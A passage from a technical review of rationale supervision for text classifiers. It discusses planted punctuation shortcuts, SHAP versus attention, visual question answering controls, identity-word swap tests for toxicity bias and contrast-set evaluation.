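Herrewijnen and colleagues then applied SHAP to 100 test texts per classifier (21 for VAST). SHAP removes different combinations of tokens, records the effect on the output and gives each token its average contribution across the combinations. They expected SHAP scores to agree better with the human rationales when the classifier had been trained on those rationales than when it had been trained on random words.

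On the full SST data with the Kullback–Leibler loss, human highlights raised the AUC of BERT's attention from 0.49 to 0.83, and random highlights raised it to 0.59. The AUC of SHAP fell from 0.64 to 0.61 with both kinds of highlights.

SHAP's AUC did change in some experiments, but it did not follow attention's. With 500 hate-speech posts and squared error, DeBERTa's attention AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.79 with human highlights and fell to 0.50 with random ones. SHAP's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.71 with either kind, and F1 also rose with both (see the table above). Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that SHAP agrees better with human rationales when a classifier performs its task well. A classifier that has learned to recognise hate speech presumably has to use some of the words that annotators highlight, however it was trained.

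They report no correlation between the AUCs of attention and SHAP, but their chart appears to show a correlation of 0.7 for BERT with human highlights on both IMDb and HateXplain, though only 0.1 on SST and none on VAST. On IMDb, both AUCs rise with the number of training texts and with F1, so the correlation may only reflect how well the classifiers were trained.

### Punctuation as a planted shortcut

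To plant the shortcut, Herrewijnen and colleagues altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 IMDb reviews. They replaced every full stop and question mark in the altered positive reviews with an exclamation mark, and every full stop and exclamation mark in the altered negative reviews with a question mark. This left the wording and sentiment unchanged, and the new punctuation was not a valid reason for the label.

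Each classifier was then tested on three versions of the test set. The first keeps the link between punctuation and label, the second leaves the reviews unaltered, and the third reverses the link, so positive reviews get question marks and negative reviews get exclamation marks. A classifier that ignores punctuation scores the same on all three, while one that relies only on punctuation gets every review right in the first version and every review wrong in the third.

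The random highlights never included exclamation or question marks. Random supervision therefore also drew attention away from the shortcut, but towards arbitrary words.

| Classifier and share of altered reviews | Test version | No supervision | Random highlights | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, squared error, 25% | Unaltered | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
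| BERT, squared error, 50% | Unaltered | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| BERT, squared error, 75% | Unaltered | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error, 25% | Unaltered | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| | Reversed | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error, 50% | Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Reversed | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
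| DeBERTa, absolute error, 75% | Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Reversed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

When the tie was kept, every classifier in the table scored between 0.95 and 1.00, so ordinary test data with the same shortcut would not have shown a difference between them.

For BERT, random highlights made almost no difference on the reversed test, while human highlights raised F1 from 0.07 to 0.27 when a quarter of the reviews were altered. Unlike in the first set of experiments, the benefit here depends on which words are highlighted. But at an F1 of 0.27, the classifier still follows the punctuation in most of the test reviews.

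### Learning the words or dropping the punctuation

The unaltered and reversed tests measure different things, as a small model shows. Let s be 1 if a review's wording is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable. Let p be 1 for exclamation marks, −1 for question marks and 0 for full stops. The classifier has the logit

z = a·s + b·p + 0.5

where a and b are the weights on wording and punctuation, and the constant 0.5 is a slight lean towards "positive". The table gives the accuracy of three such classifiers.

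| a | b | Tie kept | Full stops only | Tie reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on reviews with full stops doubles from the first row to the second, although b does not change. Replacing the exclamation marks in a favourable review with question marks lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.88 in the first row and by 0.81 in the second. The classifier has learned to use the wording, but its prediction follows the punctuation whenever the two conflict.

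BERT's results with 75% of reviews altered look like this move. Human highlights raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, an impressive gain, but F1 on the reversed test only went from 0.00 to 0.01. With 25% altered, the pattern is the opposite: F1 on unaltered reviews hardly changed, and the gain came where punctuation and wording conflict. Only this second pattern shows that the punctuation decides fewer predictions. (Real unaltered reviews have some exclamation and question marks of their own, so they are not entirely free of the shortcut.)

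A classifier can pass even the reversed test without a smaller b. With a = 4 and b = 3, it passes because the wording outweighs the punctuation. Changing the marks in a favourable review then lowers the probability by only 0.18. Reliance on the shortcut, measured by the change in the prediction, has fallen because the evidence from the wording grew stronger.

This may be why random highlights did so little for BERT. Even when top-layer attention is drawn away from punctuation, the lower layers can still pass on its information, and arbitrary words give the network no good alternative for predicting the label. Human highlights mark words that do help it predict the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it fits both parts of BERT's results.

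### Other losses, the weight λ and three seeds

The table shows the losses with some of the clearest gains, but the full results are more mixed. Human and random highlights were compared on the reversed test 30 times, across two classifiers, five losses and three levels of planting. Human highlights scored higher in 16 comparisons and random highlights in 2, and the other 12 were tied to two decimal places. Many of the ties came from BERT with 50% or 75% of reviews altered, where nearly every score was close to zero.

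With BERT, the order loss gave human highlights no advantage over random ones. At 75%, F1 on unaltered reviews was 0.76 with human highlights and 0.77 with random ones. With DeBERTa, attention mass and the Kullback–Leibler loss gave the two kinds of highlight equal scores on the reversed test at 75%. DeBERTa's squared error results are identical for both kinds of highlight at every level, even in how well attention agrees with the human rationale, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence.

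DeBERTa with the order loss scores highest on the reversed test at 75%, reaching 0.45 with human highlights. But its F1 fell to 0.85 with the tie kept and to 0.69 on unaltered reviews. A classifier that always answers "positive" would score about 0.33 on all three tests, which is well above most BERT classifiers' scores on the reversed test. A few failed runs can therefore raise the reversed score. The gains with absolute error do not have this problem, because F1 stayed at 0.98 or higher with the tie kept.

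The effect of λ is some of the better evidence that human highlights matter. To make λ comparable across losses, Herrewijnen and colleagues used the objective

L = L_cls + λ · b · L_expl

where b is now the ratio of the classification loss to the explanation loss in an untrained model. At λ = 1, the two terms start out equal. For squared error on IMDb, b is about 54 million, because squared differences between attention weights in a long review are tiny. With half of the reviews altered, they trained classifiers with values of λ up to about 150. Higher values improved F1 on the reversed test with human highlights, but not with random ones. Extra noise from a heavier loss would be expected to help both.

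A developer who chooses λ by F1 on data that contain the shortcut would miss this benefit, because classifiers score almost perfectly on such data at any weight.

Each average covers only three seeds, and the standard deviations may be unreliable. For human highlights, the paper reports the same standard deviation at 25%, 50% and 75% for every loss, which is unlikely for separate sets of runs. If the published values are correct, DeBERTa's 0.37 on the reversed test at 75% has a standard deviation of 0.24, and the 0.20 for random highlights has a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference of 0.17 is then only 1.2 times its standard error. BERT's gain at 25% looks more solid, because the random runs varied by only 0.02 and four of the five losses agree on the direction. But those losses share the same data and pretrained network, so their results are not independent.

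### Why SHAP showed no change

In the experiments with planted punctuation, SHAP's agreement with the human rationales barely changed with supervision. For BERT with 25% of reviews altered, the AUC was 0.59 without supervision and 0.58 with human highlights. For DeBERTa with 75% altered, it was 0.56 without supervision and 0.57 with human highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that supervision changes the decision process only subtly, that SHAP doesn't detect subtle changes, or both.

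Their own unsupervised classifiers provide a check on SHAP. Increasing the share of altered reviews from 25% to 75% lowered DeBERTa's F1 on the reversed test from 0.51 to 0.05, so its reliance on punctuation had clearly grown a great deal. But SHAP's AUC barely changed, going from 0.57 to 0.56. Its lack of change under supervision is therefore little evidence that reliance stayed the same.

The way the AUC is calculated explains much of this. An average IMDb review has 33 marked tokens and 456 unmarked ones. If 25 of the unmarked tokens are exclamation marks that SHAP ranks above everything else, they take part in 25/456, or 5.5%, of the comparisons between marked and unmarked tokens. If supervision moved all of them to the bottom of the ranking, the AUC would rise by only 0.055. A partial change would raise it by less, and the scores vary by 0.01 to 0.04 between seeds.

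SHAP also divides credit among tokens with the same role. If a single exclamation mark is enough to raise the logit by 3, and 25 are present, each gets a score of 0.12. A word that adds 0.2 ranks above every mark, although replacing all the marks would change the logit by 3. The reversed test replaces them all at once, so the sum of their SHAP scores would be a fairer comparison with it than the AUC of the rationale.

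A partial change in the classifier probably contributes too, since BERT still followed the punctuation in most reversed reviews. But it cannot fully explain why, at 75%, BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews rose by 0.28 under human supervision while SHAP's AUC rose by 0.01. Chance is unlikely to explain an F1 gain that large, though it could account for some of DeBERTa's smaller gains. Most likely, the results conflict because this AUC is the wrong measure for the planted shortcut. The predictions should count for more here because they show directly how the classifier responds when the cue changes.

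The same weakness affects the SHAP results on the ordinary datasets. They still show that attention can change greatly without a similar change in SHAP values, but they do not rule out a moderate change in reliance.

### Irrelevant regions in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, had already applied a random control to models that answer questions about images. Such models often guess from the question alone, for example by answering "no" to a type of question where "no" is usually correct. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to counter this by training the model's answer to be more sensitive, as measured by gradients, to image regions annotated as important.

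On VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing, an ordinary model was 40.1% accurate. HINT raised this to 48.2% with human annotations, 48.0% with inverted importance scores, and 48.1% with random scores. SCR reached 49.1% or 49.2% in every version. Random scores worked equally well when the researchers redrew them on each pass through the data.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training data, but "yes" is more common in the test data, so anything that makes the model answer "no" less often helps. With HINT, accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human annotations and to 67.2% with inverted ones. Accuracy stayed near 47% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers. On the training data, it fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with human annotations. A model trained with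 a loss that used no image regions, and only pushed the score of every answer towards zero for 1% of the training examples, reached 48.9% accuracy.

HINT did change the model's sensitivity to image regions. The rank correlation between this sensitivity and human importance scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human annotations and to about 0.05 with random ones. But accuracy rose equally in all versions, so this change does not explain the gain.

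The result was different for the planted punctuation, because random highlights hardly weakened BERT's use of it. They should have done so if the explanation loss had merely weakened whatever BERT had learned. Human highlights also did not lower F1 when the tie between punctuation and label was kept, whereas HINT and SCR lost accuracy on their training data. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for BERT's gain on the reversed test.

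Later work on images also found cases where human annotations beat random ones. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined an explanation loss with training on images whose important or unimportant regions were blanked out. On one synthetic dataset with shifted answers, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with human annotations and fell to 33.3% with random ones. This objective acts on the model's answers as well as its explanation, so the content of the annotations can affect the result in more ways.

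The quality of the annotations matters too. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) note that these models receive a list of detected objects instead of the image, and the list is often wrong. In their experiments, only 30% of training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. With the usual inputs, supervising attention lowered accuracy on shifted data by 0.9 points. After they added the missing objects to the training inputs and matched the annotations by content, supervision raised accuracy by 1.4 points over a model with the same added objects. Human annotations that point to the wrong object are not very different from random ones, so equal results from the two can be due to poor annotations or a useless method. Text rationales avoid this problem because annotators mark the same words that the classifier reads.

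### Gaming a planted-cue test

Like the bias scores for hate-speech classifiers, the punctuation scores depend only on predictions, so changing only the displayed explanation cannot improve them. But a higher score after training may still not show what a developer hopes to learn.

The unaltered test is the easiest one to improve on without relying less on the punctuation. A classifier can do this by learning the wording better, as the small model did. Reversing the link between punctuation and label prevents this, because the punctuation then supports the wrong label and other evidence has to overcome it.

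However, a model can also exploit the reversal itself. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticises methods that exploit the way VQA-CP was built. Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in testing, so a model can gain accuracy by avoiding them. The punctuation equivalent is a classifier that treats exclamation marks as negative and question marks as positive. It would do very well on the reversed test without understanding the review, but it would fail a test that kept the original link between punctuation and label. Researchers therefore need to run both tests on the same classifier. Many studies of VQA-CP instead retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before checking ordinary performance, which hid the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not retrain between tests.

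The result would also be weaker if developers chose λ, the loss or the stopping point by the reversed score, or built knowledge of the cue into training. A developer who knows that the test involves punctuation can delete it from every text, or train on copies of each review with the marks exchanged. The classifier would then pass because its predictions no longer depend on punctuation, but it could rely on any other shortcut as much as before. Human rationales are meant to help with shortcuts that nobody has identified. To test whether they do, the annotators and the people who tune the training should not know which cue the experimenter has planted, and several unrelated cues would be better than one.

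## Swapping identity words in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers can learn to flag harmless comments that name a social group because words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the abusive comments in ordinary training data. Unlike the punctuation cue, this association is not planted. A developer who knows about it can apply rationale supervision in reverse, by listing words that should not matter rather than marking those that should. The explanation loss then penalises any importance that the explainer gives the listed words.

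The usual test of the result is a counterfactual token edit, which replaces or removes an identity word so that the model's predictions for the two versions of the text can be compared. The bias scores for HateXplain don't compare two versions of the same text.

### The gap between swapped sentences

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the edit into a score. For a text x that contains an identity word, let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by exchanging that word for each of the others on a list. The gap is the mean absolute change in probability:

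gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |p(toxic | x) − p(toxic | x′)|

The score for a dataset is the average gap over all texts that contain a listed word. Taking absolute values keeps rises and falls from cancelling out.

Suppose a classifier gives "My neighbour is Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.60 and "My neighbour is Christian" a score of 0.10. Swapping the identity word changes the score by 0.50. If "My neighbour is Jewish" scores 0.40, the average gap between the first sentence and the other two is (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35. A real classifier that Garg and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments had a larger gap, giving "Some people are gay" 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

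A classifier can have a gap of zero and still respond to identity words. Garg and colleagues also trained a "blind" classifier, which receives the same placeholder in place of every listed word. Its gap is therefore zero, but it gives both of those sentences a toxicity of 0.61. Swapping one identity word for another shows whether a classifier treats them differently. To test whether it treats them all as abuse, the experimenter has to remove the word or replace it with an ordinary one, such as "tall".

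### Attribution targets for identity words

An early attempt to remove this shortcut through explanations came from Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They used a convolutional network, an older design that looks for short word patterns, and trained it on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. The supervised explainer was integrated gradients, and the objective was

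L = L_cls + λ · Σ (a_i − t_i)²

where a_i is the attribution of token i towards the toxic label and t_i is its target. Identity words had a target of 0. For every other token the target equalled the current attribution, so it added nothing to the loss. Liu and Avci chose λ = 1,000,000 by F1 on held-out comments.

The classifier was tested on templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___", each filled with different identity words, so that versions of a template differ only in that word. The last two columns of the table show the sum of the absolute differences between each identity word's error rate and the overall rate.

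| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | False-positive differences | False-negative differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity words | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity words replaced by a placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution targets | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Training reduced the average attribution of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.000, which the loss was designed to do, but the error rates on the templates are better evidence of a change in reliance. In one example, the toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141 and that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144, narrowing the gap from 0.830 to 0.003.

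The placeholder equalised the error rates just as well as the explanation loss did, but it lowered F1 on real comments by 0.12. The advantage of the explanation loss is therefore that it keeps the classifier accurate. Developers who only want equal treatment of the listed words can get it without an explainer.

### Importance averaged over contexts

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied the idea to BERT. They trained on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. For Gab, they listed 25 group identifiers that had large weights in a simpler classifier. They used ten of these for Stormfront.

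Their explainer, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), masks a word and records the change in the hate score s. It repeats this with different surrounding words, which a language model supplies, and averages the results:

φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [s(x) − s(x with w masked)]

The explanation loss is α · Σ φ(w)², summed over the listed words in the text. A simpler version, plain occlusion, takes less computation because it leaves out the sampling. As a baseline, Kennedy and colleagues deleted the listed words from all training and test texts.

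They ran the classifiers on New York Times articles that contained the listed words, without swapping any words. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every "hate" prediction as a false positive. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Training | False positives, Gab model | F1, Gab | False positives, Stormfront model | F1, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
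| Ordinary BERT | 22.2 | 67.9 | 7.7 | 55.4 |
| Listed words deleted | 10.2 | 63.4 | 7.5 | 54.6 |
| Occlusion loss, α = 0.1 | 10.6 | 64.1 | 4.6 | 53.8 |
| SOC loss, α = 0.1 | 16.8 | 69.5 | 6.1 | 55.6 |
| SOC loss, α = 1 | 9.9 | 66.7 | 4.6 | 55.0 |

With α = 1, the SOC loss more than halved the Gab model's false positives, a fall of about seven times its standard error. The share of hateful posts the model caught rose from 66.8% to 69.4%, so it had not simply become less likely to label posts hateful. Deleting the identity words reduced false positives by about as much, but lowered the share of hateful posts caught to 60.1%. The Stormfront model already had few false positives, and its improvement is less certain, at about twice the standard error.

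Because SOC averages over contexts, a word that raises the hate score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another can have an importance of zero. This suits Kennedy and colleagues, who want the classifier to keep using identity words in combination with the words around them. But swapping a word with a low SOC score can still change the hate score a lot in a particular sentence.

### Penalising attributions around a text

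An explanation loss that acts only on the training text itself leaves a similar opening. A gradient can be close to zero at the text and large nearby, as in the earlier example with the tanh function. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a region around each training point:

L_expl = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

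Here m marks the features that the model should ignore, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is a change of limited size to the marked features only. Setting ξ to zero gives the older penalty, evaluated at the unchanged input.

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the text version swaps words on a list of known spurious words for others on the list and recomputes the gradients. One variant tries random replacements and keeps the largest gradients. Another goes through the spurious words in a text one at a time, searching for the replacement that gives the largest gradient.

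The BERT experiment used planted names rather than identity words. Every positive IMDb review in the training set began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In the test set, Ghitu and colleagues inserted one of the two names at random. They report accuracy averaged over groups of test reviews and accuracy in the worst group.

| Explanation loss | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
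| None | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient at the text | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Gradient averaged over random word changes | 74.0% | 68.6% |
| Largest gradient, random replacements | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Largest gradient, searched replacements | 86.8% | 83.0% |

Without rationale supervision, BERT's predictions followed the name almost perfectly, although the name predicts the correct label for only about half of the test reviews. Every loss in the table reduced this dependence, and the search reduced it most. The worst-group results are unstable, though, with standard deviations of 19.7 points for the gradient at the text and 12.3 points for the search.

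The wider penalty should help with swaps because the change in output when one word replaces another equals the integral of the gradient along the line between the two word vectors. If the gradient's size never exceeds δ on that line, the change is at most δ times the distance between the vectors. A penalty at the original text limits the gradient only at the start of the line. The text variants also check the gradient at other words on the list, but not at the points in between, so they make a large change less likely without ruling it out.

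### Why a swap is more direct than an explainer

The change in a classifier's output after an identity word is swapped directly measures its reliance on that word, but only for that text and that replacement. Because the text stays complete, swapping avoids most of the problems with erasure scores, which rely on removing words.

An explainer can assign no importance to an identity word even when swapping the word greatly changes the classifier's output. Suppose the output is 2ic − i, where i is 1 if an identity word is present and c is 1 if a certain context word is present. For a text containing both words, integrated gradients raises i and c together from 0 to 1. At a point t along this path, the rate of change with respect to i is 2t − 1, which is negative in the first half, positive in the second and zero on average. The identity word gets an attribution of 0, so Liu and Avci's loss would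 not penalize it. But replacing the identity word with a word that the classifier ignores lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared explainers with swaps on a larger scale. They trained BERT with penalties on the importance of identity words, using a different explainer each time to measure that importance. For words about race, the penalties reduced the average change in predictions under swaps, so the model relied on those words less. The researchers then tested whether explainers could still identify the individual predictions that swaps changed most. Attention explainers became much worse at this, especially after attention supervision, while occlusion and several gradient-based explainers remained useful.

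Wang and colleagues also tried to rank classifiers by fairness using the average importance of identity words. No explainer consistently matched measuring the swap gap on a validation set, which is simpler and usually takes less computation.

Swaps also have the advantage of needing only a system's outputs, which matters more now that large language models do much of the toxicity assessment. *When to Invoke* reports that their judgements, too, are inconsistent across demographic groups. When a model writes an open-ended reply instead of a score, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares the task-relevant behaviour in the replies and does not require identical wording.

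Like comprehensiveness, the gap depends on the classifier's confidence. If an identity word adds 2 to a logit of 0, the predicted toxicity rises from 0.500 to 0.881, a gap of 0.381. If every logit is lowered by 4, the word still adds 2, but the gap shrinks to 0.101. A classifier can therefore appear fairer because it gives every comment a lower toxicity score, so experimenters should report the gap together with the difference in logits and the share of toxic comments the classifier catches.

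### Swaps that change the correct label

The score assumes that both versions should get the same prediction. Garg and colleagues call a pair asymmetric when the predictions should differ, as with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people use only the first as an insult.

Penalising every difference between swapped versions can then teach the classifier to miss abuse. One of their methods, counterfactual logit pairing, adds the difference in logits between a comment and a swapped copy to the training loss. Among test comments with identity words, the paired classifier got 83 wrong that the ordinary one got right. The researchers judged 27 of these comments to be asymmetric. The paired classifier also corrected 20 of the ordinary one's mistakes, none of them on asymmetric comments.

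Garg and colleagues focus on harmless comments, where they expect asymmetric pairs to be rarer. Applying the pairing loss only to harmless comments still reduced the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029, so the restriction did not solve the problem. The vectors of the listed words had moved close together, and a classifier uses the same vectors in every comment. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that training on swapped copies narrowed the gap for harmless texts but widened it for toxic ones.

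Automatic swaps can also produce odd sentences. For example, "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church", and a change in the prediction might reflect the unusual combination. Garg and colleagues limited their tests to texts of at most ten tokens, where swaps are more likely to make sense. People can write more natural edits by hand, but this takes longer.

### Redundant and interacting words

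Replacing one word at a time can miss reliance that two words share. Suppose a comment contains two identity words. Let a be 1 when the first word is present and 0 when it is replaced, and define b the same way for the second. The table shows the toxicity predicted by three invented classifiers that agree when both words are present and when neither is.

| Logit | Both present | First replaced | Second replaced | Both replaced |
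|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + 1.5a + 1.5b (the words add up) | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| −2 + 3 · max(a, b) (either is enough) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| −2 + 3ab (both are needed) | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

In the second classifier, replacing either word alone has no effect, although the two words together raise the toxicity score by 0.612. In the third, replacing either word alone has the same effect as replacing both, so adding the two effects would count the same dependence twice. Only replacing both words shows that all three classifiers depend equally on the pair.

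*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) makes this kind of edit by changing several sensitive words at once. It notes that researchers had mostly validated earlier methods on short texts or texts with a single sensitive word, where redundancy cannot appear.

### Training and testing with the same word list

A classifier can score nearly perfectly on a word-swapping test and still treat groups differently if the test uses the same identity words as training. Garg and colleagues measured this by training with 35 identity words and holding out 12 others. The table shows the gap on harmless comments.

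| Training | Listed words | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder for listed words | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies added to the training data | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The strongest logit pairing removed 99% of the gap for listed words but only 16% for held-out words. The classifier does rely less on the listed words, but the 99% reduction does not show that it ignores group identity in general.

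For example, "Muslim" was on the list but "Christian" was not. The ordinary classifier gave "Some people are Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04, a difference of 0.42. With the placeholder, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference grew to 0.45, while the gap for listed words fell to zero.

None of these methods uses an explanation loss, but the tests of explanation losses have the same weakness. Kennedy and colleagues selected their newspaper articles using the same words as in training, and Liu and Avci appear to have filled their templates with the words their loss targeted.

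Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, reran Kennedy and colleagues' method on misogynistic tweets to see how much its results depended on words that were in both its list and the test. The test filled templates with twelve words for women. With the original list, the subgroup AUC rose from ordinary BERT's 71.0 to 78.1, and the BPSN AUC, which falls when a classifier flags harmless mentions of a group, rose from 66.6 to 76.6. When they removed the two shared words, "woman" and "women", from the list, the scores dropped to 68.6 and 67.4, close to those of ordinary BERT.

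Those two words were only a sixth of the tested words. If they alone had improved, each would have had to gain about 43 points in subgroup AUC, which is hardly possible from an average of 71. Some of the benefit therefore probably reached the other ten words. Synonyms of listed words are an easier test than words for groups that the list leaves out.

Other words can reveal a group without naming it. Suppose a classifier gives no weight to "Muslims" or "Christians" but has the logit −2 + 2m, where m is 1 if the text mentions a mosque and 0 otherwise. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in "Muslims go to the mosque" leaves the predicted toxicity at 0.500, but changing the whole sentence to "Christians go to church" lowers it to 0.119.

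It is unclear how often explanation losses make a classifier rely on such substitutes. In Kennedy and colleagues' Gab model, "mosques" and "muhammad" were not on the list but fell 260 and 635 places in the ranking of words by importance, which suggests that the effect spread to related words. However, the ranking comes from SOC, the explainer that was supervised in training, and both words started in the top twenty, where they had little room to rise. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that a model with several shortcuts may rely more on the others when training suppresses one.

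Wang and colleagues found that a classifier can score well on identity swaps and still treat groups unequally. They trained one BERT classifier on copies of comments with the identity words exchanged. For race, the average change under swaps fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But on unedited comments, the gap between the Black and white groups in the share of toxic comments missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Swapping changes only the identity words, but comments about different groups also differ in many other words.

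## Contrast sets for sentiment and inference models

In a contrast set, someone has edited test examples so that their correct labels are different. The model's prediction should therefore usually change, whereas after an identity swap it should normally stay the same. The edits mostly fall on the words that justify the label, which are also the words annotators mark in a rationale.

### How people make contrast sets

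In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets by making small but meaningful changes to ordinary test examples. In one negative IMDb review, the premise is "promising" but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is "perfect", the film creates "a deep connection", and the label becomes positive.

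The edits are small so that any accidental cues in the original stay in place. A classifier that relies only on such a cue will give both versions the same label, and one label will be wrong. The people who wrote the edits knew the datasets well and had usually built them. They worked without seeing a model's predictions, because edits chosen to defeat one model would mainly reveal that model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

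A BERT classifier trained on IMDb was 93.8% accurate on original reviews and 84.2% accurate on 488 edited ones. People who took the same test scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the classifier's drop was not simply due to the edited reviews being harder.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected similar edits but used them for training as well as testing, whereas Gardner and colleagues deliberately provide none for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton worked on film reviews and on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Some of their inference edits revise the premise and others the hypothesis.

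### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy on a contrast set is the share of edited texts that a classifier labels correctly. Consistency is the share of groups in which it labels every version correctly, including the original. Four invented pairs, each with a positive text followed by a negative one, show how the two measures can differ across three classifiers. The first classifier interprets opinion words correctly but ignores "hardly". The second interprets all the wording correctly but labels any text with an exclamation mark positive. The third uses only punctuation and treats a full stop as negative. The table gives the number of correct labels per pair, and accuracy here covers all eight texts.

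| Pair | Ignores "hardly" | Follows "!" when present | Punctuation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A great film !" / "A dull film !" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Superb acting !" / "Poor acting !" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "A moving story ." / "A tedious story ." | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Hardly a failure ." / "Hardly a success ." | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Consistency | 75% | 50% | 0% |

The first two classifiers are equally accurate, but their mistakes are distributed differently across the pairs. The one that ignores "hardly" gets both texts in a single pair wrong. The one that follows exclamation marks gets one text wrong in each of two pairs, because it gives the favourable and unfavourable texts the same answer.

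When every group is a pair with opposite labels, it is possible to work out how often this happens. Let O and E be the accuracy on original and edited texts, C the consistency, and S the share of pairs in which both texts get the same prediction. The sum O + E counts each consistent pair twice and each same-prediction pair once, so

S = O + E − 2C

For the IMDb classifier, consistency was 77.8%, so S, the share of pairs in which the edit did not change the predicted label, is about 22%. S comes closer than any other contrast-set figure to measuring reliance on the edited words, but it misses changes in probability too small to change the label.

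Consistency also depends on group size, because one mistake fails the whole group. BoolQ has about five edits per group, so its 59.0% consistency is not comparable with IMDb's.

### Supervised sentiment classifiers on edited reviews

Joshi and colleagues ran the largest contrast-set test of rationale supervision described here. They trained BigBird classifiers on SST sentences with all eighteen combinations of three explainers and six explanation losses, using three random seeds for each combination and λ = 1. The explainers were input-times-gradient, top-layer attention, and a learned extractor from UNIREX, which they trained without its erasure losses. The explanation losses were squared error, absolute error, the Huber loss (a mixture of the first two), binary cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the order loss.

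They then tested the classifiers on Gardner and colleagues' IMDb pairs. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last column, S, is calculated from the other three.

| Explainer and loss | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Consistency | Same prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 88.4 | 85.1 | 73.9 | 25.7 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 91.1 | 89.8 | 81.5 | 18.0 |
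| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 86.0 | 83.4 | 69.7 | 29.9 |
| Attention, absolute error | 91.5 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 18.3 |
| Attention, Kullback–Leibler | 91.4 | 86.8 | 78.5 | 21.2 |
| Learned extractor, absolute error | 90.0 | 85.9 | 76.3 | 23.2 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 67.8 | 61.3 | 29.3 | 70.6 |

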